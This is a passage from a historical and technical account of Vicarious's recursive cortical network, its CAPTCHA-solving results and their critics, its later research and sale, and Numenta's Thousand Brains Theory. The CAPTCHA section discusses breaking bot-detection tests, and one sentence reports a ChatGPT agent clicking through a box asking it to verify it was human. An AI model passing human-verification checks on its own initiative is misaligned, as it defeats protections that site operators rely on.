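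Convolutional networks and the first HTM also use pools, but without lateral connections. The Vicarious paper *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) argues that leaving them out gives a poor representation of shape, because the parts of an object can then drift independently.

A T-junction contains the same two strokes as a corner but joins them differently. RCN therefore gives each parent feature its own copies of the strokes, with separate lateral connections.

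### The joint probability

Let x be a complete description of a scene, with a value for every letter, part, variant and surface patch. The model scores it by adding up terms that each involve only a few variables:

log P(x) = Σf_object + Σf_OR + Σf_pool + Σf_lateral + Σf_surface + Σf_image − log Z

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| f_object | A penalty for each object present, since any given object is more likely to be absent |
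| f_OR | 0 if a part is on exactly when at least one of its parents is on; otherwise −∞ |
| f_pool | 0 if the pool and all its M variants are off; −log M if the pool and exactly one variant are on; otherwise −∞ |
| f_lateral | 0 if two neighbouring variants fit together; −∞ if they don't |
| f_surface | The edge and appearance rule above |
| f_image | How well the edges and surfaces match the actual pixels |

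The OR rule also ensures that all the parts of a feature are present, because a feature that is on turns on every one of its parts. The lateral term in the table forbids a poor fit, but it can be changed to penalize one instead. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and cancels out when the program compares two explanations of the same image.

To draw a letter, the program runs the model from the top down, turning on the letter and its pools, choosing variants that fit together, and filling in the surfaces. Recognition means finding the hidden values that give the highest total for a given image. A program can do this exactly and quickly in a network without loops, but with loops the problem is NP-hard in general, as *Hierarchical compositional feature learning* (2016) explains for a related model from Vicarious. This means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable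 time. RCN has many loops, because parts have several possible parents and neighbouring pools constrain one another.

It therefore relies on belief propagation, a method in which the variables and rules repeatedly exchange numbers, called messages, with their neighbours. For a variable that is on or off, the number is the logarithm of the odds that it is on. George and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find the right answer in a network like this. It works well in practice if the messages travel in a suitable order and each update moves them only part of the way to their new values.

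### Recognising an A

A simplified letter A has three mid-level features, which are the peak and the two junctions where the crossbar meets the legs. With invented scores, recognition goes like this:

1. Edge detectors examine every position in the image. A stroke that leans like a slash gets a high score where the left leg runs.
2. Each pool takes the score of its best variant and subtracts log M for the freedom to choose. If the best of nine positions scores 4.0, the pool passes up 4.0 − log 9 = 1.8. Short-range lateral messages favour edges that continue their neighbours.
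3. The features for the peak and the junctions add up the messages from their pools.
4. Another set of pools lets the peak and the junctions shift a little, so the same model fits a wide A and a narrow one. The variable for A adds up their messages. If its total is high enough, A becomes a candidate.
5. A downward pass starts from the candidate and works out where each part would have to be.

The downward pass is necessary because the upward pass scores letters too highly. Suppose the left junction scores 4.0 a row higher than expected and the right junction scores 4.0 a row lower. The upward pass counts their contribution as 8.0 − 2 log 9 = 3.6. But the lateral connections don't allow a crossbar that steep, and the best level pair scores only 3.0 and 3.5, which reduces the contribution to 6.5 − 2 log 9 = 2.1. If the other parts fit badly too, the program rejects the A. If they fit well,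 it traces the letter, showing which edges in the image belong to it.

### Two letters that overlap

George and colleagues illustrate the harder case with the letters "un" pushed so close together that part of the image looks like an "m". The right stem of the "u" and the whole "n" form the three stems of an "m" and one of its two arches.

Suppose an explanation gains 2 points for each of the six strokes in "un" that it includes. It loses 1 point for the missing arch of the m and 2 points for each letter it contains.

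| Explanation | Strokes | Missing arch | Letters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 8 | −1 | −2 | 5 |
| u | 6 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| n | 6 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| m and u | 12 | −1 | −4 | 7 |
| u and n | 12 | 0 | −4 | 8 |
| m, u and n | 12 | −1 | −6 | 5 |

The m is the best single letter, but u and n together explain the image best. The OR rule counts the right stem of the u only once. If the program instead added the scores of separate letters, that stem would count twice, so m and u would beat u and n by 9 points to 8.

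Statisticians call this effect explaining away: evidence for one cause weakens the case for another. In belief propagation it happens through the messages. Suppose a stroke with evidence s could belong to either of two letters, and r is the log-odds of the rival letter according to everything except this stroke. For the version of the method that seeks the single best explanation, the equations reduce to:

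- message = min(s, −r) if r is negative
- message = min(0, s + r) if r is positive

At first the program treats every letter as absent, so r = −2 and both m and u get the full 2 points from the shared stem. But the u also has two strokes of its own, worth 4 points. Subtracting the 2-point penalty for the letter gives r = 4 − 2 = 2, and the message from the shared stem to the m becomes min(0, 2 + 2) = 0.

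The order of the messages matters because if every letter updated at once, the m and the n would cancel each other's support from the three strokes they share. Both would drop out, return in the next round, and repeat this cycle indefinitely. So RCN checks the strong candidates one by one on the downward pass. The final step chooses the set of candidates that best explains the whole image. Since the number of possible sets doubles with each added candidate, the *Science* paper uses an approximate form of dynamic programming, a method that builds the solution to a large problem from solutions to smaller ones.

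The patent describes a simpler procedure. The program removes the part of the image it has matched to an object and then searches the rest. It also traces winning features back down the network to find any edge it has counted twice, and corrects the features' scores.

### Hidden and erased parts

People recognise a partly covered object much more easily than the same object with the covered parts erased, even when the visible parts are identical. George and colleagues found the same difference in RCN for objects and handwritten digits.

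The model counts a missing edge as evidence against an object if the area where it expected the edge is blank, but not if another object covers that area. Suppose a letter has eight strokes, six of them visible. Each visible stroke adds 2 points, and each stroke missing from a blank area subtracts 3. If the other two strokes are erased, the letter scores 12 − 6 = 6. If they are covered, it scores 12. The model can also use the downward and lateral messages to fill in where the hidden edges probably run.

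### Learning from a few clean examples

RCN learns without backpropagation. *Recursive Cortical Network*, an explainer of the code that Vicarious released, describes how the program stores a training image. Edge detectors turn the image into a map of edges. The program keeps one edge, suppresses all others within a certain radius, and repeats this until it has covered the outline. This leaves a short list of edges, each with an orientation, a row and a column.

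The list is already a usable model of the letter. Each entry becomes the centre of a pool that allows the edge to shift, and lateral connections join pools that are neighbours along the outline. A model built from a single clean A therefore also covers many bent and stretched versions. This is the main reason RCN needs less training data than a standard deep network, which has to learn from examples, or from altered copies of them, that a bent A is still an A.

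With more levels, the program also has to find parts that several objects share. In the patent's method, the program compares a new image with the features it already has, starting from the top level. A picture of a cat might match a known leg and a known head. The program removes the matched areas, stores the rest as new low-level features, and builds higher ones from them. The patent also describes training with pools that can't shift at first, then widening them up to a set limit once the program has memorised an object exactly.

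The program described in the patent could also form pools from video by grouping features that appear close together in time, as the first HTM did. The 2025 paper lists this only as a possible extension, so the published network reads letters without using sequences, which were central to *On Intelligence*.

The released code is narrower than the full model. *science rcn* describes it as an unoptimised two-level version for classifying handwritten digits.

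### What the designers built in

Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) contrasts RCN with networks that learn from scratch. It calls the structure present before training "scaffolding" and assumes that evolution gave the neocortex something similar. The program learns the outline features, the lateral connections and the settings of the surface model. The designers supplied the rest:

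- edge detectors for a fixed set of orientations
- the separation of outlines from surfaces, and of objects from background
- the alternating levels of features and pools
- the OR and pool rules
- limits on how far a part may shift
- the order in which messages travel
- clean training images of individual objects

George and colleagues defend such assumptions with a theorem that no learning algorithm can be efficient at every problem. An algorithm with more built-in assumptions needs less data but suits fewer problems. They point out that people are bad at remembering QR codes, which don't look like anything in nature, while a convolutional network can learn to classify them.

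The argument is sound, but it also limits what RCN's success with letters can show. RCN learns letters quickly largely because of its knowledge about outlines, which would not help it understand a sentence or plan a journey. George and colleagues suggest that separating smooth regions from sharp boundaries might also suit speech and other natural signals. But RCN is a model of one visual pathway, and according to the 2025 paper, some of its details probably apply only there.

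### The claimed links with the visual cortex

The Vicarious researchers cite a biological finding for nearly every part of the design. In the table, "blobs" are small patches of the primary visual cortex that respond mainly to colour and other surface properties, while the areas between them respond mainly to edges.

| Design choice | Finding cited | Does the finding dictate the choice? |
|---|---|---|
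| Separate outlines and surfaces | Blobs and the areas between them | No. It suggests a separation but not these rules, and image processing researchers had a similar idea |
| Lateral connections | Long sideways fibres link columns that prefer similar angles, and neurons respond more to a bar with aligned bars beside it | No. Other models explain them differently |
| Several copies of each feature | Neurons descended from the same parent cell tend to prefer the same angle | No. It is compatible with copies that serve different contexts |
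| Hierarchy | Neurons in higher visual areas respond to larger parts of the scene and more complex shapes | No. It supports a hierarchy in general, and convolutional networks have one too |
| Downward messages and explaining away | Most connections between cortical areas run in both directions | No. Feedback could do many other jobs |
| Features that only add evidence, never subtract it | People can attend to one of two overlapping objects | No. It sets a task that a model must perform |
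| Two copies of each edge, one for each side | Some neurons respond according to which side of an edge the object is on | Close to it for the information represented, but not for the method |
| Order of messages | Responses to outlines and surfaces develop at different speeds | No. The researchers found that an order based on this worked better |

Lateral connections have some of the best support. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a review of feedback in vision, explains that they are appealing because smooth outlines come in too many forms to store as templates, but a few local rules applied repeatedly can piece them together. But *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) notes that researchers have proposed both one-way and recurrent methods for grouping contours. *Contextual Integration in Cortical and Convolutional Neural Networks* derives lateral connections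 from a different probabilistic model. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* discusses researchers' disagreement about how far the visual system works generatively.

On the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 093 Dileep George*, George said that biology provides "some set of hints" while the model provides the full set of computations. The model would not work without one particular component, and when the researchers later looked for a place for it in the brain, only the thalamus fitted. In the 2025 paper, the thalamus performs the explaining away between one cortical area and the next.

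George, Lavin and colleagues also worked from the model to the anatomy for the rest of the circuit. Their 2018 paper, *Cortical Microcircuits from a Generative Vision Model*, treats a cortical column as one on-or-off variable, such as whether there is a vertical edge at a particular location. Layer 4 collects the evidence from below, layers 2 and 3 handle the lateral connections and pools, and layer 5 sends output through the thalamus. In the fuller 2025 version, layer 5 also combines evidence from above and below, and layer 6 sends messages back down.

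George had already fitted a different algorithm to the same anatomy. In his 2009 paper with Hawkins, layers 2 and 3 stored sequences, whereas in RCN they join up contours. The known wiring constrains the algorithm so loosely that one researcher could assign the same layers two very different jobs. George and colleagues say that other arrangements of the circuit are possible and call theirs a starting point.

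The model reproduces some illusions without special training. It fills in the missing edges of figures like the Kanizsa square. These edges appear late, after a downward pass, and they also appear late in recordings from the visual cortex. The model also reproduces neon colour spreading, in which people see a faint tint fill a shape that has no complete outline. In RCN, the filled-in outline stops the colour from spreading further. These results support a role for feedback and for interaction between outlines and surfaces, but the first HTM, which used a different algorithm, also filled in a Kanizsa square.

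More specific predictions could provide a stronger test. The 2018 paper predicts that a column has separate neurons for receiving messages from a neighbouring pool and for sending them. The 2025 paper predicts that attention to an object will reduce activity from the background in particular layers. An older objection to treating a column as a single variable is that rats and squirrels have neurons tuned to edges, but those neurons aren't arranged in columns. Related neurons scattered among others might do the same job, but then the column would not be the unit.

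## The CAPTCHA results of 2013 and 2017 and what followed at Vicarious

In October 2013 Vicarious announced its best-known result, software that it said could solve CAPTCHAs from major websites 90% of the time. The company offered a video as evidence but did not explain the method until the 2017 *Science* paper, which described the recursive cortical network (RCN) behind the claim and gave scores that outsiders could check.

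### A video and no paper

Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had already received as many as 50 claims to have beaten it, according to Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*. He said it was hard to tell how much better Vicarious's technology was than other work in the field. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford professor who had taught Dileep George as a doctoral student, thought it was "probably a pretty good advance" but wanted to know more. Yann LeCun, whose convolutional network Maltoni had compared with the first HTM, was more critical. He said the brain had inspired plenty of impressive vision results, and that the people behind them had published their work and used benchmarks so others could compare the methods.

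George replied that publishing was "very constraining", because it makes researchers think one paper and one year ahead. His co-founder, D. Scott Phoenix, added that Vicarious didn't want to give spammers ideas. Phoenix repeated this second reason in Science Friday's *I Am Not A Robot. Or Am I?* (2017), saying the company had wanted to give websites time to switch to other tests. That is a decent reason to hold back a working CAPTCHA solver, but it doesn't explain why Vicarious gave no scores on standard sets of photographs, which would have been no use to a spammer and would have answered LeCun.

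Vicarious had the funding for long-term research. It had raised $15 million in 2012, in a round led by Good Ventures, the investment firm of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos also invested. Vicarious was a "flexible-purpose corporation", a California legal form that lets a company pursue a public benefit at the expense of profit. Phoenix told Scientific American that the company did not expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028.

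Both founders presented the CAPTCHA solver as a step towards general intelligence. Phoenix restated the idea of a common cortical algorithm, describing the neocortex as "a single repeated element that happens over and over again" and saying that the software also consisted of repeated elements. George said that an algorithm that "solves vision in general" would be a general AI system, and that CAPTCHAs were a stepping stone to it. The argument had two steps, from distorted letters to vision and from vision to intelligence, but in 2013 Vicarious had shown evidence only that its software could read the letters.

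### The solve rates

The *Science* paper tested RCN on text from four sources. Vicarious gives these rates for a single model:

| Source of the CAPTCHAs | Solved |
|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA (Google) | 66.6% |
| BotDetect | 64.4% |
| Yahoo | 57.4% |
| PayPal | 57.1% |

When the researchers tuned the model to one CAPTCHA style, it solved up to 90%. This matches the figure announced in 2013, so that claim was probably true as a best case but not as a typical result.

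A solve means getting the entire string right. RCN got 5.7% of individual reCAPTCHA characters wrong. If a string has seven characters and the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.943⁷, or 66%, which is almost exactly the reported rate. People solved about 87% of the same reCAPTCHAs, since some of the images have more than one reasonable reading.

Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA scheme broken if a program can solve 1% of its puzzles. The threshold is low because a program can try again after failing. At 1% it needs 100 attempts on average, and at 66.6% it needs one and a half. RCN passed the threshold by a wide margin on all four schemes, but a program that failed 98 times out of 100 would also have broken them. Breaking a scheme shows that it is insecure, but the comparison with people is much more informative about a program's vision.

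The strongest part of the result is how little training data RCN needed. *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs* explains that, for reCAPTCHA, RCN trained on five clean examples of each character from the Georgia typeface. Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes* puts the total at a few hundred characters and the training time at minutes. The program had to infer how those letters might look when bent and pushed together.

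For comparison, the researchers trained a convolutional network on 2.3 million images of actual CAPTCHA strings. It solved 89.9%, well above RCN. But the *Science* paper reports that its accuracy fell to 38.4% with 15% more space between letters and to 7% with 25% more, changes that a person barely notices. RCN handled the wider spacing. Vicarious made these test images itself, but there is no reason to doubt the effect, because other researchers had found similar brittleness a few months earlier.

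### Words in photographs and handwritten digits

The second major test was reading scene text, meaning words in photographs, such as shop signs. RCN did better than deep networks on a standard benchmark, scoring about two percentage points higher than Google's PhotoOCR with far less training data.

The researchers also tested RCN on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. When both systems were trained on only a few examples of each digit, RCN did better than a convolutional network. Kinds of noise that were absent from training hurt the convolutional network significantly more than RCN. RCN could also draw plausible new versions of a handwritten character from one example.

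These tests measured learning from little data and coping with unfamiliar conditions, the abilities Vicarious said it cared about. They were also about as favourable to RCN as tests could be, because a digit is a thin outline on a plain background and RCN has a great deal of knowledge about outlines built in. Maltoni's experiments with the first HTM had already shown that a method built around simple shapes can outperform others with few examples and then fall behind as the task grows.

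### Three figures for the data saving

News reports gave at least three different numbers for how much less data RCN needed. The numbers come from different comparisons, and the origin of one is unclear.

- **300-fold** belongs to scene text. The abstract of the *Science* paper, which George posts on his website, ties it explicitly to that benchmark. The baseline was a deep network trained on millions of examples, so even a three-hundredth of its data is thousands of examples. RCN did not learn to read shop signs from a handful of letters.
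- **50,000-fold** belongs to reCAPTCHA. The baseline was the convolutional network with 2.3 million training images. Simanaitis (2017), in *GOTCHA, CAPTCHA!*, quotes this figure and the 300-fold one from the paper side by side.
- **5,000-fold** appears on the Science Friday page, which says RCN was as accurate as deep learning or better with about 5,000 times fewer training images. It doesn't name a baseline.

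The 50,000 figure probably comes from counting the characters in the network's training images rather than the images themselves. Five examples of each of the 52 upper- and lower-case letters would make 260 characters. Dividing 2.3 million images by 260 gives only about 8,800. But if each image contains seven characters, the network trained on about 16 million characters, and dividing that by 260 gives about 62,000, which is close to the published ratio.

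The 5,000 may be 50,000 with a zero missing, or it may come from a different division, since 2.3 million divided by the 500 reCAPTCHA images Vicarious set aside for training is 4,600. Either way, the sentence containing it is wrong, because the network in the CAPTCHA comparison was more accurate than RCN on ordinary reCAPTCHAs. "As good or better" is true only of the scene-text test, where the saving was 300-fold.

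Even when quoted correctly, the 50,000-fold figure has a more basic problem. It is based on how much data one particular network used, and nobody had established that a network needed that much.

### What other programs could already do

George told WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017) that previous attempts had exploited weaknesses in one kind of CAPTCHA, which the designers could fix with slight changes. This was true of many early attacks, which used hand-written rules to cut the image into letters and then recognised each letter separately, but it was no longer true of the best attacks.

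Two months after the Vicarious announcement, Goodfellow, Bulatov, Ibarz and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a network that Google had built to read house numbers. To see whether it could read other text, they trained a version with nine convolutional layers on millions of images from reCAPTCHA, the leading CAPTCHA scheme, using the puzzles its makers considered hardest. The network read the whole word at once, without cutting it up first, and got 99.8% right on another 100,000 of these images, a score that *New Cognitive Deep-Learning CAPTCHA* also cites. By the end of 2013, a published deep-learning result had therefore beaten the 90% that Vicarious claimed.

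*The End is Nigh* (Aigrain and Mitchell, 2014) describes a solver intended to be more general. Aigrain and Mitchell point out that the standard approach is limited because someone has to write new rules for separating the letters in each scheme. Their program learned to separate and recognise letters in a single step. With no adjustment between schemes, it solved about a third of reCAPTCHAs and 5% of Yahoo's, which was enough to break both three years before the *Science* paper. RCN later did far better on Yahoo's, solving 57%.

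Both of these systems relied on many examples, so neither result undermines the claim about data, but a third approach began to undermine it. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017), which appeared seven months before the *Science* paper, describes writing programs that draw CAPTCHAs in a given style and training networks on the output. Such a program draws each puzzle from a known answer, so nobody has to label anything. The networks were accurate and fast, but brittle if the real puzzles differed from the drawn ones. Improving the drawing program made them more robust.

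If a computer can draw millions of training images overnight, most of the work of making the training set is writing the drawing program. Someone still has to do this for each style, though, and in that respect RCN was more convenient. Both approaches need people to supply a model of how letters become images. RCN runs that model backwards for every new image, while the synthetic-data approach uses it once, to produce training examples.

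### The rerun on Vicarious's own images

The most direct challenge came a year later, in *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed (2018) at Assiut University in Egypt. The code Vicarious released handled only digits, but to its credit the company had also released its reCAPTCHA images, 500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The three researchers trained a convolutional network on 475 of the training images and used the other 25 to check its progress.

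They made up for the small number of images by altering them at random during training. Each time the network processed an image, the program stretched or skewed it, warped it slightly on a coarse grid, and sometimes swapped light and dark. This gave the network a version of RCN's built-in tolerance for bent letters.

| Solver | Training data | reCAPTCHA strings wrong | Characters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
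| RCN | Five clean examples per character | 33.4% | 5.7% |
| Yousef and colleagues, unaltered images | 475 CAPTCHAs | 21.7% | 3.8% |
| Yousef and colleagues, altered images | 475 CAPTCHAs | 12.9% | 2.1% |
| Yousef and colleagues, altered images, deeper network | 475 CAPTCHAs | 12.3% | 2.0% |
| People | None | 12.6% | Not measured |

The deeper network made about as many errors as people did and little more than a third as many as RCN. The real gap with RCN is wider, because the networks had to distinguish capitals from small letters, which RCN did not, and worked from images at half the resolution.

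This network reached 87.7% accuracy with 475 training images, about 4,800 times fewer than Vicarious's baseline network needed to reach 89.9%. Most of RCN's 50,000-fold saving therefore came from the choice of baseline. At seven characters per image, the 475 images contain about 3,300 characters, roughly 13 times as many as the 260 RCN used. A 13-fold saving is still useful, but RCN made nearly three times as many errors.

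The comparison isn't entirely fair to RCN, which learned its letters from clean type, while the network trained on the style it was tested on. A person can read a new style of CAPTCHA without practising on it, and RCN came closer to that. Yousef and colleagues did not test whether their network could move from reCAPTCHA to Yahoo without new examples, or whether wider spacing would make it less accurate. It may well have failed such tests. But RCN probably relied on some real CAPTCHAs too. Its designers had 500 labelled ones for training, and tuning it to a particular style raised its score towards 90%.

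The same kind of network, trained separately for each task, also set records on house numbers, licence plates and English and Arabic handwriting. George had told Live Science in 2017 that machine-learning CAPTCHA solvers needed millions of training images, but a year later they no longer did.

### From letters to vision in general

Vicarious's 2017 post defended the choice of CAPTCHAs by citing the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who said that the central problem in AI is to understand the letter A. There are endless ways to draw an A, and people recognise ones they have never seen before. Hofstadter thought a program that could handle letters as flexibly as people do would need "full-scale artificial intelligence". If he was right, progress on letters would also be progress on AI in general.

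Even if Hofstadter was right, CAPTCHAs test only a small part of that flexibility. He had in mind the inventiveness of type designers, who make an A out of three dots or a pair of trousers. Nearly everyone has to be able to read a CAPTCHA in a few seconds, so it consists of ordinary letters that have been bent, crowded or cluttered. Google's network solved 99.8% of these and nobody considered it a general intelligence, which should have settled whether solving CAPTCHAs requires one. Vicarious conceded that it was still far from recognising an A with human fluidity.

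A better argument rests on how RCN solved CAPTCHAs. It needed few examples, it could trace each letter as well as name it, and its accuracy didn't collapse when the spacing changed. Brenden Lake, who studies how people learn concepts from few examples, told Live Science that the paper showed how principles taken from the study of mind and brain can make learning algorithms "more human-like and more powerful". That is a reasonable reading of the results on letters, but those results don't show whether the same principles would work on anything else.

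Photographs were the obvious next test. Letters are flat and come from a short, known list, and their colour and texture don't matter. A dog's shape varies with its breed and with whether it is running or asleep, and its fur is often a better clue than its outline. The *Science* paper includes pictures in which RCN finds several real objects in a cluttered scene, but these are demonstrations with a small number of known objects. The paper gives no score on ImageNet, where by 2017 the best entry's top five guesses missed the correct category for only about 2% of the photographs.

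The researchers knew one reason for the gap. The published version of RCN ignored colour and texture on its first, upward pass and used them only after it had found candidate shapes. They acknowledged that a system needs this information from the start to do well on images rich in colour and texture, and that convolutional networks use it. The design that made RCN so efficient with letters was therefore a handicap on photographs. Vicarious never published results showing that it had overcome this.

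### The reply from Vicarious

George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli answered this sort of criticism in their 2020 paper. They had chosen CAPTCHAs because people can solve new styles without specific training, and they wanted a model that generalised in the same way. Their aim was a single model that could classify an image, separate an object from its background, fill in a missing part and reason about what was covering what, all without retraining, rather than accuracy on one task. A standard network of the time needed separate training for each task.

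RCN did all of this with letters and simple objects, which counts in its favour. The solve rates don't measure this, and neither does the rerun by Yousef and colleagues, whose network could only recognise text.

George and colleagues accepted that a unified model might do worse in the short term than networks trained for a single task, but predicted that "in the longer term these models are likely to win out" through data efficiency and strong generalisation. They compared each deep network to an organism adapted to its own niche, like a frog that is exceptional at catching flies. Unified models did win out, but they were deep networks. GPT-3, which OpenAI had presented five months before the paper came out, could already translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after a few examples in its prompt. Later models also handle images, and a user can ask one model to name an object,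 outline it or guess what is behind it.

Data efficiency is harder to judge. These models train on far more text and images than any person encounters, so they don't support the idea that deep learning is efficient from scratch. Once trained, though, they can often learn a new task from a few examples. They acquire from data the prior knowledge that RCN's designers put in by hand, and they have turned out to be far more useful than systems like RCN to a user with a new problem and five examples.

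### CAPTCHAs after 2017

By the time the *Science* paper appeared, many websites had already stopped using distorted text. Some asked visitors to click on pictures of street signs or storefronts, and others checked mouse movements and cookies. Those tests have been no more secure. Plesner (2024) tested programs on reCAPTCHA v2, Google's picture version, and found that they did at least as well as people, and perhaps better. The service relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide who was human, so its decision depended only partly on the pictures.

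In July 2025, during a routine task, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent clicked through a box asking it to verify that it was human. Attackers have since moved on to puzzles where the visitor drags a piece into place, as *Attacking Slide Puzzle CAPTCHAs Based on Time and Space Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) describes. Its reference list includes attacks on tests that require visual reasoning, one of which used a language model. Asked in 2017 whether AI would break the picture tests too, Phoenix told Science Friday, "I think someday". The programs that later broke them used deep learning, and RCN played no visible part.

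### Schema Networks and cloned graphs

Vicarious did not stop at vision. In 2017 a team led by Ken Kansky published Schema Networks, a program that learns how a simple video game works and then plans its moves. It describes the game as a set of objects with on-or-off attributes, such as "there is a ball here". Each schema is a small rule listing conditions that together make an attribute true at the next moment. If several schemas lead to the same attribute, any one of them is enough:

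next attribute = (all conditions of schema 1 hold) OR (all conditions of schema 2 hold) OR …

To plan, the program starts from a future reward and works back through the rules to find actions that would produce it. RCN looks for the causes of an image in much the same way, and both use belief propagation.

The team trained Schema Networks on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and then changed the game. They moved the paddle, put an unbreakable wall in the middle, or removed the bricks and had the program keep several balls in the air. The program still played well without further training, while a deep reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error from rewards, did much worse. George and colleagues later cited this as evidence that deep networks learn responses without a model of the world.

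Other researchers also found this brittleness. But Schema Networks received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to learn to identify them from the screen, which is the hardest part of playing from it. Breakout's physics also consists of a few local rules of the kind schemas can express. The method's assumptions fitted the task closely, as RCN's had fitted letters, and Vicarious did not show that the method could handle a much more complex world.

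A third line of work turned to the hippocampus, which helps animals find their way around. Suppose a rat explores a room with four identical corners. What it senses at a corner doesn't reveal which one it is in. George and his colleagues built a model that keeps several copies, or clones, of each possible observation. All the clones of "corner" stand for the same sensation, but each has its own connections to what comes before and after. The model learns the probability of moving from one clone to another under each action a:

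P(z′ | z, a)

where z is the current clone and z′ the next. Training adjusts these probabilities until the recorded sequences become as likely as possible. If one corner comes just after a doorway and another just after a window, they end up with different clones, and the connections between clones form a map of the room. The model can then plan a route it has never taken.

The cloned graph keeps separate copies of an element for different contexts, as the second HTM does to keep ABCD and XBCY apart. Some years after the split, both companies had thus come to rely on the same idea for sequences. HTM learns by changing each synapse locally, while the cloned graph fits all its probabilities to one overall measure. The Brain Inspired notes from December 2020 describe the cloned units as an extension of RCN, which also keeps separate copies of a feature for different contexts.

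As neuroscience, this was some of Vicarious's best work. The model reproduced the behaviour of cells in the mouse hippocampus that fire on one lap of a track but not on other, identical laps. The model was not a step towards a product, and its tests used small rooms and short lists of observations.

### Robots and the sale to Alphabet

By then, Vicarious's business had become robotics. Phoenix told Science Friday in 2017 that the company was already using its vision technique in robots that handle objects, and that "the future of AI is all about robots". He thought motors, sensors and plastics had become cheap, and that robots were rare only because nobody could control them well enough. Vicarious went on to supply robots that picked, sorted and packed goods in warehouses and factories, using RCN to find and track the objects. This was a much smaller goal than the one in 2013, but a sensible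 use for a system that learns an object's shape from a few examples, since warehouses get new products all the time.

In April 2022 Alphabet's robotics software company, Intrinsic, bought Vicarious. Press reports put the price at about $100 million. That was substantial for a robotics business with some good engineers, but a company close to general intelligence would have sold for far more, so Intrinsic evidently did not think Vicarious was one. George and a group of researchers went to Google DeepMind, another part of Alphabet and one of the leading deep learning laboratories. The sale ended Vicarious's time as an independent company six years before 2028, the date Phoenix had given for full AI.

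RCN is now mainly a theory of the brain. The 2025 paper on brain circuits that George and colleagues wrote at DeepMind does not present it as a competitor to DeepMind's deep networks. George and his co-authors had already moved some way towards such networks in 2020, when they wrote that learning complex graphical models, the family to which RCN belongs, "remains a significant challenge". They added that general intelligence would probably require combining such models with gradient-based training, the method behind deep learning.

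## Numenta's Thousand Brains Theory and the Monty system, 2017 to 2026

In Numenta's 2016 tests, the second HTM received a stream of numbers or symbols and had no influence on what came next. But what a finger or an eye senses next depends on how it moves. In 2017 Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui published a theory of how cortical columns could learn from movement, and by 2019 Hawkins and his colleagues had extended it into the Thousand Brains Theory. In this theory, each column learns complete models of objects, and columns vote on what they are sensing. The brain would then hold thousands of models of a coffee mug, hence the name.

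### A model in every column

The central idea is the reference frame, a coordinate system attached to an object. A column stores each thing it senses together with the place on the object where it sensed it. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, divide the work between the layers of the cortex:

1. Layer 4 receives the sensed feature, such as a curved edge under a fingertip.
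2. Cells in layer 6a represent the fingertip's location on the object. When the finger moves, movement signals update this location, much as a navigator works out a ship's position from its speed and heading.
3. Connections between the two layers tie each feature to its location.
4. Layer 3 represents the whole object and stays the same while the finger moves.

A column that represents where the finger is and where it is going can look up what the finger should feel next. This provides a mechanism that the altered-door example in *On Intelligence* lacked in 2004. The model stores the knob at a particular place on the door, so if the knob has moved an inch, the fingers touch it at a place where the model has nothing stored.

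The theory's account of how the cortex represents locations is based on grid cells, neurons that track where an animal is in a room. Researchers found them in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, which adjoins the hippocampus. Grid cells come in groups, and each group repeats its pattern of activity at its own spacing. Suppose three groups have 5, 7 and 8 cells, and each step forward activates the next cell in each group, returning to the first cell after the last. The same combination recurs only after 5 × 7 × 8 = 280 steps, so 20 cells can distinguish 280 places. Hawkins and his colleagues predict that similar cells exist in layer 6 throughout the neocortex. The theory depends heavily on this prediction, which nobody has confirmed for the cortex as a whole.

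Voting between columns speeds up recognition. A person using one finger has to explore a mug for a while to recognise it, but can often do so in a single grasp with the whole hand. In the theory, long-range connections link the layer 3 cells that represent the same object in different columns. A column that has identified the object signals this to the others, and columns that have not identified it can together narrow the possibilities to objects that fit all their input.

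In 2004 Hawkins thought that low regions of the hierarchy handled edges and high regions handled faces. In the Thousand Brains Theory, even the primary sensory areas model whole objects, and the levels above combine these into larger ones, such as wheels and a frame into a bicycle. Hawkins and colleagues argue that this explains why the primary areas for sight, hearing and touch connect directly with one another. Recognising a dog helps predict what the ear will hear far more than seeing an edge does. That is a fair point, though such connections could also carry something much simpler, such as the timing of an event.

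The 2025 paper also proposes that cells in the thalamus rotate incoming signals to match the stored model, which would explain why a reader who tilts their head still recognises the letters. Each cell would pass on one of several inputs, selected by signals from layer 6b. Hawkins and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys tilted in a chair, in which some neurons in the primary visual cortex kept their response to an edge whatever the animal's angle. The recordings show that the brain compensates for the tilt early, but not that the thalamus makes the correction. A stricter prediction is that neurons that respond to an edge at one particular place on a familiar object should keep responding when somebody turns the object. Experimenters have so far tested this only with squares, which look the same after a quarter turn.

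The anatomists' doubts about columns apply fully to the Thousand Brains Theory, which was not true of HTM. The theory also changes the roles of the cortical layers again. Layer 3, which joined up contours in Vicarious's recursive cortical network (RCN), now represents an object's identity.

### Hawkins's new forecast

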